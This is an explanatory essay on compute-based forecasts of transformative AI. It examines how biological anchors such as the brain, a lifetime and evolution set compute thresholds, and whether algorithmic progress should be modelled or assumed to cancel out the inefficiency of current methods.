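# Algorithmic progress in compute-based AI forecasts: whether to leave it out or model it

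## How a compute threshold becomes a predicted date

Compute-based forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) predict when a very capable system will arrive. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train the system, then works out in which year somebody could afford that much. A prominent example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report by Ajeya Cotra (2020), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra based her estimates of the required computation on the human brain and on evolution. The requirement falls over time as researchers find ways to train an equally capable system with less computation, and a forecaster has to decide whether to model that trend or leave it out.

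In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview Filan published in 2021, Cotra traced this approach to the 1990s and to writers such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. They estimated the brain's computing power and used the falling price of chips to predict when a computer that powerful would cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. They expected human-level AI at that point, which gave dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought these dates were too early because a computer that could run a brain is of little use without the program. Finding the program by training also takes computation, usually far more than running it, and her report tries to estimate how much.

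### Units and terms

A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that its training takes. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of FLOP it performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an NVIDIA A100, a chip for AI work, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at 312 trillion FLOP/s. The two units are easy to confuse. A footnote in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, expands FLOP as operations "per second".

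The totals are so large and so uncertain that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra's median estimates for a neural network on the scale of the human brain run from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP, or eight to fifteen orders of magnitude more.

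These forecasts often try to predict when transformative AI will arrive. Karnofsky's 2016 *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* defined this as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra made the idea measurable by requiring economic growth ten times faster than today's, which would cut an economy's doubling time from about 25 years to two and a half. Her forecast is for something narrower, a single trained model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it.

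A compute threshold is the amount of training compute that a forecaster considers enough for transformative or human-level AI. It differs from legal compute thresholds, such as the 10^25 FLOP above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

### The crossing condition

Some notation makes the structure of the forecast plain.

- C(t) is the largest training run, in FLOP, that some developer could afford in year t.
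- A(t) is the efficiency that better methods have added since a base year. In the base year itself A = 1.
- R is the training compute that the system would require with the methods of the base year.

The predicted date is the first year t in which

C(t) × A(t) ≥ R.

Cotra's report uses 2020 as the base year. Dividing both sides of the condition by A(t) gives C(t) ≥ R / A(t), which yields the same date but treats algorithmic progress as a falling requirement instead of a more valuable FLOP. Cotra uses a requirement that halves every few years, while *GATE* uses a FLOP that is worth more each year.

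R is the hardest term to estimate, and Cotra told Filan that her distribution for it spans about 22 orders of magnitude. A model like hers therefore gives the probability that the system is affordable by each year t, which is the probability that R is at most C(t) × A(t). When people quote one date from such a model, they usually mean the median, the year in which this probability reaches one half. Affordability is only a proxy for arrival, because several specialised systems might together have a transformative effect before anyone could afford the single large model, or the compute might be affordable before suitable training data and environments exist.

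C(t) depends on what a developer is willing to spend, how much computing a dollar buys, and how long the training run lasts. *GATE* puts the price of an H100, a later NVIDIA chip, at about $30,000 for roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. Thirty million dollars would then buy a thousand H100s, which would perform about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days at full speed. A real run of this size would cost more, since the chips also need power, cooling and fast connections. Doubling the budget, halving the price of chips or extending the run to 200 days would each double the total computation.

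Growth rates multiply in the same way. According to Epoch AI's 2022 guide to Cotra's report, she assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years and that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Compute per dollar would then grow 1.32x a year and spending 1.41x, so C would grow about 1.9x a year for as long as both trends last. Astral Codex Ten points out that she ignored the length of the training run. This amounts to holding it constant.

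Leaving algorithmic progress out means setting A = 1 permanently, so that only growth in C can close the gap. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* explicitly assumes no significant improvement in algorithms or methods for the next 20 to 50 years, beyond the work needed to train larger models, though it warns that such advances could reduce the requirement considerably. The forecasts of the 1990s, as Cotra describes them, also had no term for A.

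A is easily counted as part of the price of compute. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, describes advances in hardware and software as together making computing power cheaper. Both can lower a developer's bill, but a cheaper chip lets the developer perform more FLOP for the same money, while a better algorithm achieves the same result with fewer FLOP. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) treats the two as separate causes of falling training costs. Karnofsky estimated that, as of 2021, training a model larger than the human brain on the hardest human tasks would cost about a million trillion dollars, and he imagined budgets that might grow to a trillion dollars and beyond. With a trillion-dollar budget, the cost would still have to fall by a factor of about a million, and if A stays at 1, a lower price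 per FLOP has to supply nearly all of that reduction.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019, matching the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, took 44 times fewer FLOP than training AlexNet had. The saving may come from a new architecture or a better training procedure. In most measurements it also includes better data, so an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter uses the term "software progress" instead.

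The same essay describes a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, on a logarithmic scale, and capability on the vertical axis. With a fixed set of methods, more compute gives more capability, so the line rises. A better method, such as a better way to filter the training data, reduces the compute needed for each level of capability and shifts the whole line to the left. The size of the shift, as a factor, is the efficiency gain. If the line moves left by a factor of three, a run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method reaches a capability that would have needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the old one.

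That larger number is the run's effective compute, which is its physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since the base year. For the largest affordable run, it is the left-hand side of the crossing condition. *GATE* measures it in a separate unit, the effective FLOP, and gives the dollar cost of effective computing capacity as 1 / (H × S). H is the number of physical FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware provides, and S is the number of effective FLOP per physical FLOP, so doubling either one halves the cost.

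The graph shows both how much less compute is needed for the same capability (reading across) and how much more capability the same compute gives (reading upwards). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both. A forecast built on a threshold needs the saving in compute, because R is the amount of compute needed for a capability fixed in advance.

This picture is simplified in ways that matter for forecasting. A single number A(t) is enough only if the old and new lines are parallel, so that a better method saves the same factor in a small run as in a large one. If the new line is steeper, the saving grows with the size of the run, and A depends on C as well as on the year. Also, some shifts to the left don't help at the frontier. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about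 3% of the training compute, but BERT had to be trained first. This kind of copying, called distillation, reduces the compute needed to match an existing capability. It does not by itself let the developer with the largest run go beyond that capability, so forecasters should be wary of counting it in A when they predict the date of a system that nobody has built.

What A includes also depends on what C includes. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the compute used in pre-training, the large initial run. They cite estimates that later enhancements such as fine-tuning can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Under their method, those gains count as efficiency.

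Researchers report the rate of progress as either a halving time or a yearly factor. If the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every h months, A grows by a factor of 2^(12/h) each year. Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 16 months for image classifiers, which is about 1.7x a year. Cutting the halving time in half squares the yearly factor, so a halving time of 8 months is about 2.8x a year. A yearly factor of 3x corresponds to a halving time of about seven and a half months.

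A small example shows what this does to a date. Suppose that R is 1,000 times the largest run that anyone can afford today, and that C grows 4x a year, roughly the rate that Heim and Koessler give for training compute since 2010. With A = 1 the gap closes in 5 years, since 4^5 is 1,024. If A also grows 3x a year, effective compute grows 12x a year and the gap closes in about 2.8 years. With A at the slower 1.7x a year, it takes about 3.6 years. In general, for a gap G and yearly factors c and a, the wait is

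T = log G / (log c + log a).

At steady rates, leaving A out multiplies the wait by the same factor whatever the size of the gap. If physical compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic progress adds 3x, that factor is about 1.8, so a million-fold gap takes 10 years to close instead of 5.6. These rates are close to the Epoch AI figures quoted by Astral Codex Ten, 3.6x a year for physical compute and 3.0x for algorithmic progress, though the measurements are much less certain than the arithmetic.

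### Algorithmic progress as a confound

A is a trend to extrapolate, but it also confounds estimates of R. A confound is a factor that affects the outcome and changes along with the cause under study, so an observer can mistake its effect for the effect of that cause. Algorithmic progress changes how much capability a FLOP yields in the same years that the number of FLOP is growing. A plot of capability against physical compute for successive models therefore mixes gains from more compute with gains from better algorithms, so one cannot credit the whole gain to compute.

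The jumps become visible when two models are trained with the same amount of compute. The essay from Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Both models used the same training compute, so compute cannot explain the difference. Such comparisons take some effort to find. Hernandez and Brown observed that most research papers report overall performance, and that separating efficiency gains from gains due to more computation takes additional work.

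At the rates in the example above, C grows 16x and A grows 9x in two years. With frozen methods, the same gain in capability would have taken 144 times as much compute. A forecaster who credits the whole gain to compute will conclude that 16 times as much is enough for a step of that size. If she extrapolates from there to transformative AI and treats the result as the requirement with today's methods, her R will be too low, and if she then multiplies C(t) by A(t), she will count the same progress twice. If she leaves A out, the slope of her trend line already includes algorithmic progress, but her date is sound only if compute and algorithms keep improving at the same relative pace as before.

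## Which algorithm a compute threshold assumes

Forecasters rarely directly estimate R, the compute required with the base year's methods. They usually start from something that already produces intelligence, such as a brain, and estimate how much computation it performs. The resulting threshold assumes the efficiency of a particular method, called its reference algorithm, which may be the brain's own way of working, natural selection, or machine learning in a stated year. A(t) measures improvement on the base year's methods, so dividing a threshold by A(t) makes sense only if the threshold describes those methods.

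### Efficient code for the whole brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by comparing the retina with robot vision programs that did some of the same work. The retina handles about ten images a second and makes about a million detections of edges and motion in each. A vision program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

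Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, about a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two figures agree. This is weak support for the estimate, since Moravec had no independent measure of that efficiency.

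Moravec's estimate assumes efficient, largely hand-written code. The 100 instructions come from vision programs that already worked, and multiplying by 100,000 assumes equally efficient programs for language, planning and everything else the brain does. His total allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He meant it for "very efficient programs" that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a summary of a book chapter, likewise rates the brain at 100 million MIPS "of efficient computation".

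He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Based on the falling price of computing, he expected suitable computers in the 2020s and home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

These are dates for hardware. Cotra complained to Filan that such forecasts leave out the search for the program. Moravec gave software no separate term, but he did discuss it. He held that AI programs improve at the same pace as researchers' computers. Most researchers had worked with about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, and he blamed the field's slow progress on that. Hand-crafted programs did best on such machines, but at around 100 MIPS learning from examples worked better, as it did for optical character recognition, because programs had too many parameters for programmers to adjust. He expected robots to acquire their skills from big computers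 at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own. A year on such a machine would come to about 3 × 10^24 instructions, close to the 10^24 FLOP that Cotra later calculated for the first 32 years of a human brain.

### A simulated childhood

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, built the period of learning into the threshold by multiplying the cost of simulating a brain by eighteen years. OpenAI had found that the compute of the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, and he wanted to know which milestones the trend would pass if it lasted. An AI at this "human-childhood milestone" should be able to learn what an eighteen-year-old can do, provided that it has

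- a "similarly efficient algorithm" for learning diverse tasks, in its use of both compute and data,
- similar knowledge built into its architecture,
- similar data, and
- enough computation to simulate a brain for eighteen years, in sufficient detail to capture its intellectual performance.

Only the last condition concerns the amount of compute.

AI Impacts, a research group, had collected estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain, with a median of 10^18 FLOP/s. Eighteen years at this rate is about 7 million petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP, so the milestone's median is about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The range is 200 to 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 2 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^33 FLOP.

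Part of that range arises because the estimates are for different algorithms. The lowest, Moravec's, is for efficient code that doesn't simulate neurons. The median corresponds roughly to the Hodgkin-Huxley model, an electrically realistic model of a neuron that takes about 1.2 million FLOP to simulate one neuron for one second. The highest is for simulating the brain's metabolism as well. Carey noted that the brain might use only a fraction of the computation needed to simulate it, so the approach could overstate the requirement by one or more orders of magnitude.

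The condition about efficiency was false of AI systems in 2018, at least in their use of data. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, needed about 2.5 million games against itself to become superhuman, which is nearly 300 years of play at an hour a game. Carey's second milestone therefore assumes that the simulated brain runs for 300 years instead of eighteen, which raises the median about sixteenfold, to roughly 10^28 FLOP. This estimate combines AlphaGo Zero's data efficiency with a simulated brain's computation per second. Carey did not think the factor was exactly right. General intelligence probably takes more examples than Go does, but AlphaGo Zero started with no prior knowledge of the game, and the original AlphaGo, which had studied human games, needed about a tenth as many. If later methods learn from fewer examples, the 300-year figure should fall.

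### Repeating evolution

Natural selection produced the brain's learning algorithm through a long search. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated how much computation it would take to repeat that search. They counted neurons, because testing an artificial creature's fitness would plausibly require simulating how its brain develops, learns and thinks. The world has about 10^19 insects. If each had the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, they would have 10^24 in total, which Shulman and Bostrom raised to 10^25 to include all other animals. A computer that simulated these neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would have to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the neuron model is.

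The low end of Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, 10^31 FLOP/s, looks like a slip. Their least demanding neuron models need about 1 FLOP/s each, so running 10^25 of these neurons a billion times faster than in nature would take 10^34 FLOP/s. Carey recomputed the total from the same inputs, and his low end, about 3 × 10^41 FLOP, agrees with the higher figure. The difference affects their comparison with Moore's law. At their rate of one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, a century adds about fifteen orders of magnitude to the 10^16 FLOP/s of the fastest supercomputer of the time. This almost reaches 10^31 FLOP/s but falls short of 10^34 by a factor of about a thousand.

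The reference algorithm is natural selection, which leaves an engineer plenty of room for improvement. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that selection is not directed at intelligence and spends much of its power on unrelated traits, such as immune defences against parasites. It also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck in local optima that a person would notice and avoid. They did not know how much computation an engineer would save by removing these inefficiencies, and said it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Making the approach feasible might require savings of as many as 30 orders of magnitude. Carey added that the evolutionary estimate includes the computation needed to discover the learning algorithm, whereas human designers will probably supply most of it using very little computation.

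### Machine learning as of 2020

The neural-network anchors to which Cotra gives most weight also begin with the brain, but they use it only to set the size of the model. Her central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s. She supposes that a transformative model would need ten times as much, to allow for the state of neural-network architectures in 2020, and that it would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The training compute is then

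F × H × K × P^α,

where F is the compute that the model uses per second of its own experience and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points it needs. Cotra took this term from the way data requirements grow in existing models, with α around 0.8. A larger model costs more to run and also needs more data, so raising F tenfold raises the training compute about a hundredfold.

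H is the horizon length, the amount of experience needed to judge whether one version of the model does better than another. It can be about a second for predicting the next word, but it might be months if the model has to become good at learning new skills. Cotra suspected that evolution had selected animals for this ability over whole generations. Her short, medium and long versions differ only in H.

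She has three further anchors, and the table below gives the medians of all six. Each anchor's weight is her probability that it is the right guide to the requirement.

| Anchor | Basis of the number | Median (FLOP) | Weight | Reference algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^24 before correction; about 10^27 after it; about 10^28 after a further adjustment | 5% | Human learning, then corrected to 2020 machine learning |
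| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, H about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% | 2020 machine learning |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, but only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of the human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 2020 training methods, with an architecture as compact as the genome |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, H about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2020 machine learning |
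| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, H about a year | 10^38 | 15% | 2020 machine learning |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | Natural selection |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolutionary amount is too little. Cotra estimated that amount by imagining an average population of 10^21 creatures with the nervous systems of small worms, each performing 10^4 FLOP/s for 10^16 seconds. The result is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range.

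The genome anchor assumes a kind of architecture that nobody had in 2020, and Cotra doubted that researchers could design one quickly. She found the anchor's number more believable as a guess at how many long-horizon data points an ordinary network would need.

The base year of 2020 is approximate, because Cotra's definition of the requirement allows researchers roughly two to five years to design the system. A forecaster who starts counting A at once may therefore count some of the early improvements twice. Progress can also change H. Cotra thought that human feedback, imitation and splitting long tasks into short steps might reduce the horizon to minutes, and that this was more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. She wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more probable over time. Her medians for the long and short horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, so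 if the horizon did shorten this much, the requirement could fall much further than a steady yearly factor would predict.

### When progress should lower a threshold

Suppose that B is a threshold based on some reference algorithm, and that L is the factor by which the methods of the base year need more training compute than that algorithm to reach the same capability. Then R = B × L, and the requirement in year t is

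B × L / A(t).

For the neural-network anchors, the reference algorithm is the machine learning of 2020. With 2020 as the base year, L is 1 and the threshold needs no correction, but it has to fall as methods improve. Astral Codex Ten puts algorithmic progress since 2020 at about 200% a year, whereas Cotra had assumed 30%. Over five years, the faster rate divides the threshold by 243 and the slower one by less than four.

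If a threshold assumes algorithms as efficient as the brain, L is probably well above 1, and a forecaster needs to multiply the threshold by L before dividing it by A(t). If L is 1,000, Carey's median of 6 × 10^26 FLOP becomes 6 × 10^29. If A then grows 3x a year, the requirement returns to 6 × 10^26 after a little over six years and keeps falling. A forecaster who divides the uncorrected figure by A(t) assumes that the methods of the base year already match the brain. If physical compute grows 4x a year, her date is about 2.8 years too early. If she applies the correction but ignores later algorithmic progress by holding A at 1, her date is too late.

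Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS is a rate for running a finished program, so a total for training that program has to be estimated before the same treatment can be applied. His L is especially hard to estimate because, although efficient code for detecting edges existed in 1998, there was no adequate program to compare with for most of what a brain does.

For evolution, L is probably far below 1, so the correction lowers the threshold. Cotra thought that smaller populations and clearer signals of fitness would reduce the computation needed, but she left L at about 1. She feared she had undercounted evolution's computation in other respects. Lowering the anchor by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below her long-horizon estimate, even though that estimate assumes a better way of searching.

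The lifetime anchor is a harder case because it starts from a brain's 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied that figure by about 1,000 for inefficiency, a factor she chose to reflect how sophisticated architectures and algorithms seemed as of 2020. The resulting 10^27 FLOP is therefore an estimate of what 2020 methods would need, not a description of a brain, and progress after 2020 should lower it. Her further adjustment to 10^28 FLOP is also tied to 2020. She reduced the probability of requirements below 10^27 FLOP because some company would otherwise probably have trained such a model already, which is evidence only about the methods companies had by then.

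Another forecaster might multiply by 1,000 to mean that methods will still be 1,000 times less efficient than the brain when the system arrives. That factor already includes all progress up to that date, so dividing by A(t) would count it twice. Both readings give the same product, so the forecaster has to state which year's methods the factor describes.

If the correction factor is tied to a date, it shrinks as algorithms improve, and the corrected threshold can eventually fall below the uncorrected one. At 1.7x a year, a thousandfold lag disappears in 13 years. Stopping the decline at that point makes sense only if one believes the brain's algorithm is about the best possible. Cotra set no such floor, and wrote that in future years her distribution might include amounts smaller than 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of her figure for a lifetime.

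The size of L matters much more than these details, and Cotra's own anchors imply different values for it. The short-horizon anchor is 10^7 times the uncorrected lifetime figure and the long-horizon anchor is 10^14 times, although all three start from the same estimate of the brain's speed. *Special sauce* is an informal name for whatever makes the brain's algorithm better than current ones. *A review of the Bio Anchors report* argues that uncertainty about how much special sauce there is may dominate the debate about dates. Someone who thinks there is a lot may not find Cotra's calculation persuasive at all.

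### Biological figures as upper bounds

Some people who find these numbers too uncertain for a central estimate still use them as upper bounds. If researchers can find an algorithm at least as good as biology's by the time they have as much compute as biology used, they should need no more than that amount. A better algorithm would need less, so a forecaster can set A to 1 without making the bound false.

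All of this assumes that algorithms keep up with hardware, as Moravec expected. But Carey estimates that by 2018 the largest AI experiment had already used more compute than a brain would use in eighteen years at Moravec's rate, and it had produced a Go program. Either Moravec's figure for the brain is too low, or researchers had the compute before they had the algorithm. The bound fails in both cases, though a higher estimate of the brain's computation would fix it in the first.

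Evolution gives a much higher bound but requires a much weaker assumption, that researchers can match a blind search. Cotra thought there was about a 90% chance that evolution's compute or less would be enough with 2020 algorithms. She pointed out that training AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, took less compute than her estimate for a single second of evolution, so by that comparison it should be no more capable than the first animals with neurons. *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* uses energy to check her estimate of 10^41 FLOP. Converting joules into FLOP at the rate of the human body gives a limit of 2 × 10^40 FLOP, and using the rate of the human brain gives 6 × 10^40, both a little below her estimate.

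Repeating evolution's result could take more computation than evolution used. Shulman and Bostrom observed that every intelligent species will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, however rarely that happens elsewhere. If only one planet with life in 10^1000 produces human-level intelligence, a computer that repeats the Earth's amount of search will almost certainly fail. They judged that the evolutionary record rules out many of the ways in which intelligence could be this hard to evolve, but not all of them. Counting neurons also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which nature provided. They thought a simple artificial environment would probably be enough, but if it has to be physically realistic, the figure is too low to be an upper bound.

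The neural-network anchors can serve as upper bounds for a different reason. Better methods can only reduce the compute that 2020 methods would need, so leaving A out can only make the estimate too high. But this holds only if 2020 methods could produce the system at all. They might improve with compute up to some scale and then level off, in which case R is infinite and dividing it by A doesn't give a finite estimate. Cotra thought there was about an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount of compute or less would be enough with 2020 algorithms, but could see how someone else might say one third.

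## The argument that progress cancels the inefficiency of current methods

A forecaster who bases a compute threshold on the brain should raise it because current methods are less efficient than the brain, and lower it as those methods improve. According to the offset argument, she can skip both corrections because they roughly cancel. By the time anyone can afford as much training compute as a brain uses, researchers will have made their methods about as efficient as the brain, so the uncorrected threshold gives about the right date.

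Published forecasts contain pieces of this argument. Carey made a similarly efficient algorithm a condition of his human-childhood milestone, and Moravec expected software to keep pace with hardware. Neither they nor Cotra set out the whole argument, so the version below is a reconstruction.

### Dewey's reason for leaving progress out

Daniel Dewey set A to 1 more openly than most. In his 2021 *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, he asked whether foreseeable training runs could produce networks that match human abilities. He considered budgets of $1 billion to $100 billion for a single run. The upper end is what a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo might spend. The largest runs of the time got about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and he expected this to rise to between 10^19 and 10^23 over the following decades. The largest runs would then reach 10^28 to 10^34 FLOP.

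To see what such runs could achieve, Dewey estimated how large a network would have to be to do anything a brain can do in one second. Based on a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith on the brain's computing power, he estimated that a second of brain activity amounts to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP. A network that performs 10 FLOP per parameter each time it runs would need 10^12 to 10^16 parameters to match this. Dewey assumed that the brain performs as well as a network of this size trained until more data no longer helps. Training a network about twice as large and stopping sooner takes less compute, so he doubled the range. According to the 2020 scaling laws, networks in the doubled range would need between 10^12 and 10^26 data points.

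Dewey mostly wanted upper bounds, so leaving out better methods was safe. He did not claim that future progress makes up for anything.

One step in Dewey's calculation does leave room for that claim. He assumed that a network performs as well as a brain when both use the same amount of computation. If the networks of 2021 needed ten times as much computation as a brain for the same performance, his bound on their size would be ten times too low. Someone could then apply the offset argument to the computation needed to run a network, and defend the bound by saying that the improvements he left out would make up for the inefficiency.

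Methods improved about a year into the period of 20 to 50 years in which they were assumed to stand still. By mid-2022 Dewey had added a note that his page already felt out of date, because models like Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, seemed to get the best results by spending extra computation on more data instead of more parameters. He had not checked how this affected his estimates.

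### The premises

With B for the threshold and L for the inefficiency of the base year's methods, as before, the argument goes as follows.

1. A system as efficient as nature would need B FLOP of training compute.
2. The methods of the base year need L times as much, and L is greater than 1.
3. By the year in which B becomes affordable, algorithmic progress will have reduced the requirement by a factor of about L.
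4. The forecaster can therefore compare B directly with the compute that developers can afford.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but a forecaster needs a rough idea of both L and the future rate of progress to know whether progress will remove a factor of about L in time. Both are hard to estimate, and the argument is attractive because it seems to avoid the need for either estimate.

### When the two errors cancel

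If A grows by a factor of a every year, the requirement after t years is

B × L / a^t.

This equals B only when a^t = L, which happens after

t* = log L / log a

years. If B becomes affordable before t*, methods are still less efficient than nature and the uncorrected forecast is too early. If B becomes affordable after t*, methods have overtaken nature and the forecast is too late.

The table gives t* in years for several values of L and several rates of progress.

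| Rate of algorithmic progress | L = 10 | L = 1,000 | L = 10^5 | L = 10^7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves every 2.5 years | 8.3 | 25 | 42 | 58 |
| Requirement halves every 16 months | 4.4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |
| 3x a year | 2.1 | 6.3 | 10 | 15 |
| 10x a year | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Even for an L of 1,000, then, the errors might cancel after 3 years or after 25, depending on the rate.

The resulting error in the date is smaller than the error in the requirement, because compute grows so quickly. If the uncorrected forecast puts the system T years away, and physical compute grows by a factor of c a year, the corrected date is later by

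(log L − T × log a) / (log c + log a)

years. A negative result means that the corrected date is earlier. Take L = 1,000, physical compute growing 4x a year and algorithms improving 3x a year. If the uncorrected forecast says 3 years, progress has removed only a factor of 27 by then, current methods still need 37 times too much, and the corrected date is 1.5 years later. If the uncorrected forecast says 15 years, progress has removed a factor of 14 million, and the forecast overstates the requirement about 14,000 times. The corrected date is 3.9 years earlier.

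The errors sometimes cancel. The largest training run of 2019, AlphaStar's, took about 10^23 FLOP. If physical compute had then grown 4x a year, it would have reached Carey's median of 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 6.3 years, in 2025. Algorithmic progress of 3x a year would have removed an L of 1,000 in the same 6.3 years, so the corrected and uncorrected forecasts agree almost exactly. If the compute required had instead halved every 16 months, progress would have removed only a factor of about 26 by then, and the corrected date would be nearly two years later. But 2025 ended without the tenfold acceleration of economic growth that Cotra requires of transformative AI, so if the two errors did cancel, some other assumption was wrong.

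It is hard to think of a reason why the errors should cancel in general. The year B becomes affordable depends on budgets and chip prices, while the year methods match nature depends on how far behind they started and how quickly researchers improve them. Moravec's view that programs improve at the same pace as researchers' computers would make a equal c. By the time B was affordable, algorithms would then have improved by the same factor by which physical compute had to grow, but the errors would cancel only if L also equalled that factor. If the threshold were a million times the largest present run, for example, current methods would have to be a million times less efficient than nature.

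The argument works better if nature's efficiency is a floor, meaning that no method can work with less than B. The requirement then falls until t* and stays at B. The forecaster's uncorrected date is right if B becomes affordable at t* or later and too early if B becomes affordable sooner, but it is never too late. In the example above, the 15-year forecast becomes exactly right, while the 3-year forecast is still 1.5 years too early. If the requirement halves only every 2.5 years, the 15-year forecast is also too early, by about 1.7 years. So someone who believes in the floor should treat the uncorrected date as the earliest likely one.

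### How inefficient current methods are

Cotra's probability distribution for L, the factor she applied to the lifetime anchor, was centred on 1,000. Byrnes (2021) quotes two of her reasons and disputes both in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*.

One reason is that, as Cotra observed, many models already needed orders of magnitude more data than a person sees in a lifetime. The other is an informal survey comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, which found that the inventions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thought that the brain's FLOP/s resembles an organism's running energy, and that its total FLOP over a lifetime resembles the energy needed to make the organism. A factor of 1,000 lies where the two ranges meet. Even if everyone agrees that algorithms improve 3x a year, t* ranges from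 about 2 years for a factor of 10 to about 10 years for a factor of 100,000.

Whether current methods seem to waste data depends on how one counts it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates that a brain receives about 5 × 10^16 bits through its sensory nerves over 30 years of waking life, assuming a million nerve fibres carrying 100 bits a second each. That is some 10,000 times the data used to train GPT-3, so a forecaster who counts raw sensory input will see little evidence of waste. The estimate is high, however, because it assumes that every fibre carries signals at its maximum rate, and most of what the eye sends from one moment to the next is repetition. A forecaster who counts words instead will see a great deal of evidence of waste, because GPT-3 was trained on far more text than any person could read.

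L is the product of two ratios: how much computation the model performs per second of experience compared with a brain, and how much experience it needs compared with a childhood. One ratio can be below 1 while the other is far above it. Cotra thought the lifetime anchor would most plausibly be true if a model with 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per second of experience were enough, which is a thousandth of her figure for the brain or less. A run of 10^27 FLOP at 10^12 FLOP per second gives the model 10^15 seconds of experience, about a million childhoods. L would then be 1,000 because the model uses a thousandth of the brain's computation per second but needs a million times as much experience. She found this unlikely because it implies that architectures designed by humans are much more efficient than those produced by natural selection, and this is one reason she gave the anchor so little weight.

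### The objection from brain-like algorithms

Byrnes assumed, without fully believing it, that human intelligence rests on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep neural networks, that people could understand this algorithm, and that they will eventually discover it and build transformative AI with it. Cotra's report more or less explicitly sets this possibility aside. If it is true, the amount of data that neural networks need is irrelevant, because an algorithm like the brain's should learn from about as little data as a brain does.

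Byrnes also thought that the comparison with older technologies counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is an estimate of how much computation a digital computer would need to match a brain, so it already includes the translation of neurons and synapses into machine operations. Byrnes converted this figure into electricity. At 5 billion FLOP per joule, the computer would draw 200 kilowatts, while a brain runs on about 20 watts, so the computer is already 10,000 times less efficient. Adding another factor of 1,000 because human artefacts are generally worse than natural ones would raise the estimate to 200 megawatts without good reason.

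This objection is convincing for the compute needed to run a machine, which Carlsmith's figure covers, but weaker for learning. Carlsmith estimated how much computation a brain performs, and a machine that matches this could still need many more years of experience than a child. Byrnes avoids this problem by assuming that the machine learns the way the brain does. Neural networks don't, so including a factor for their extra experience isn't double counting.

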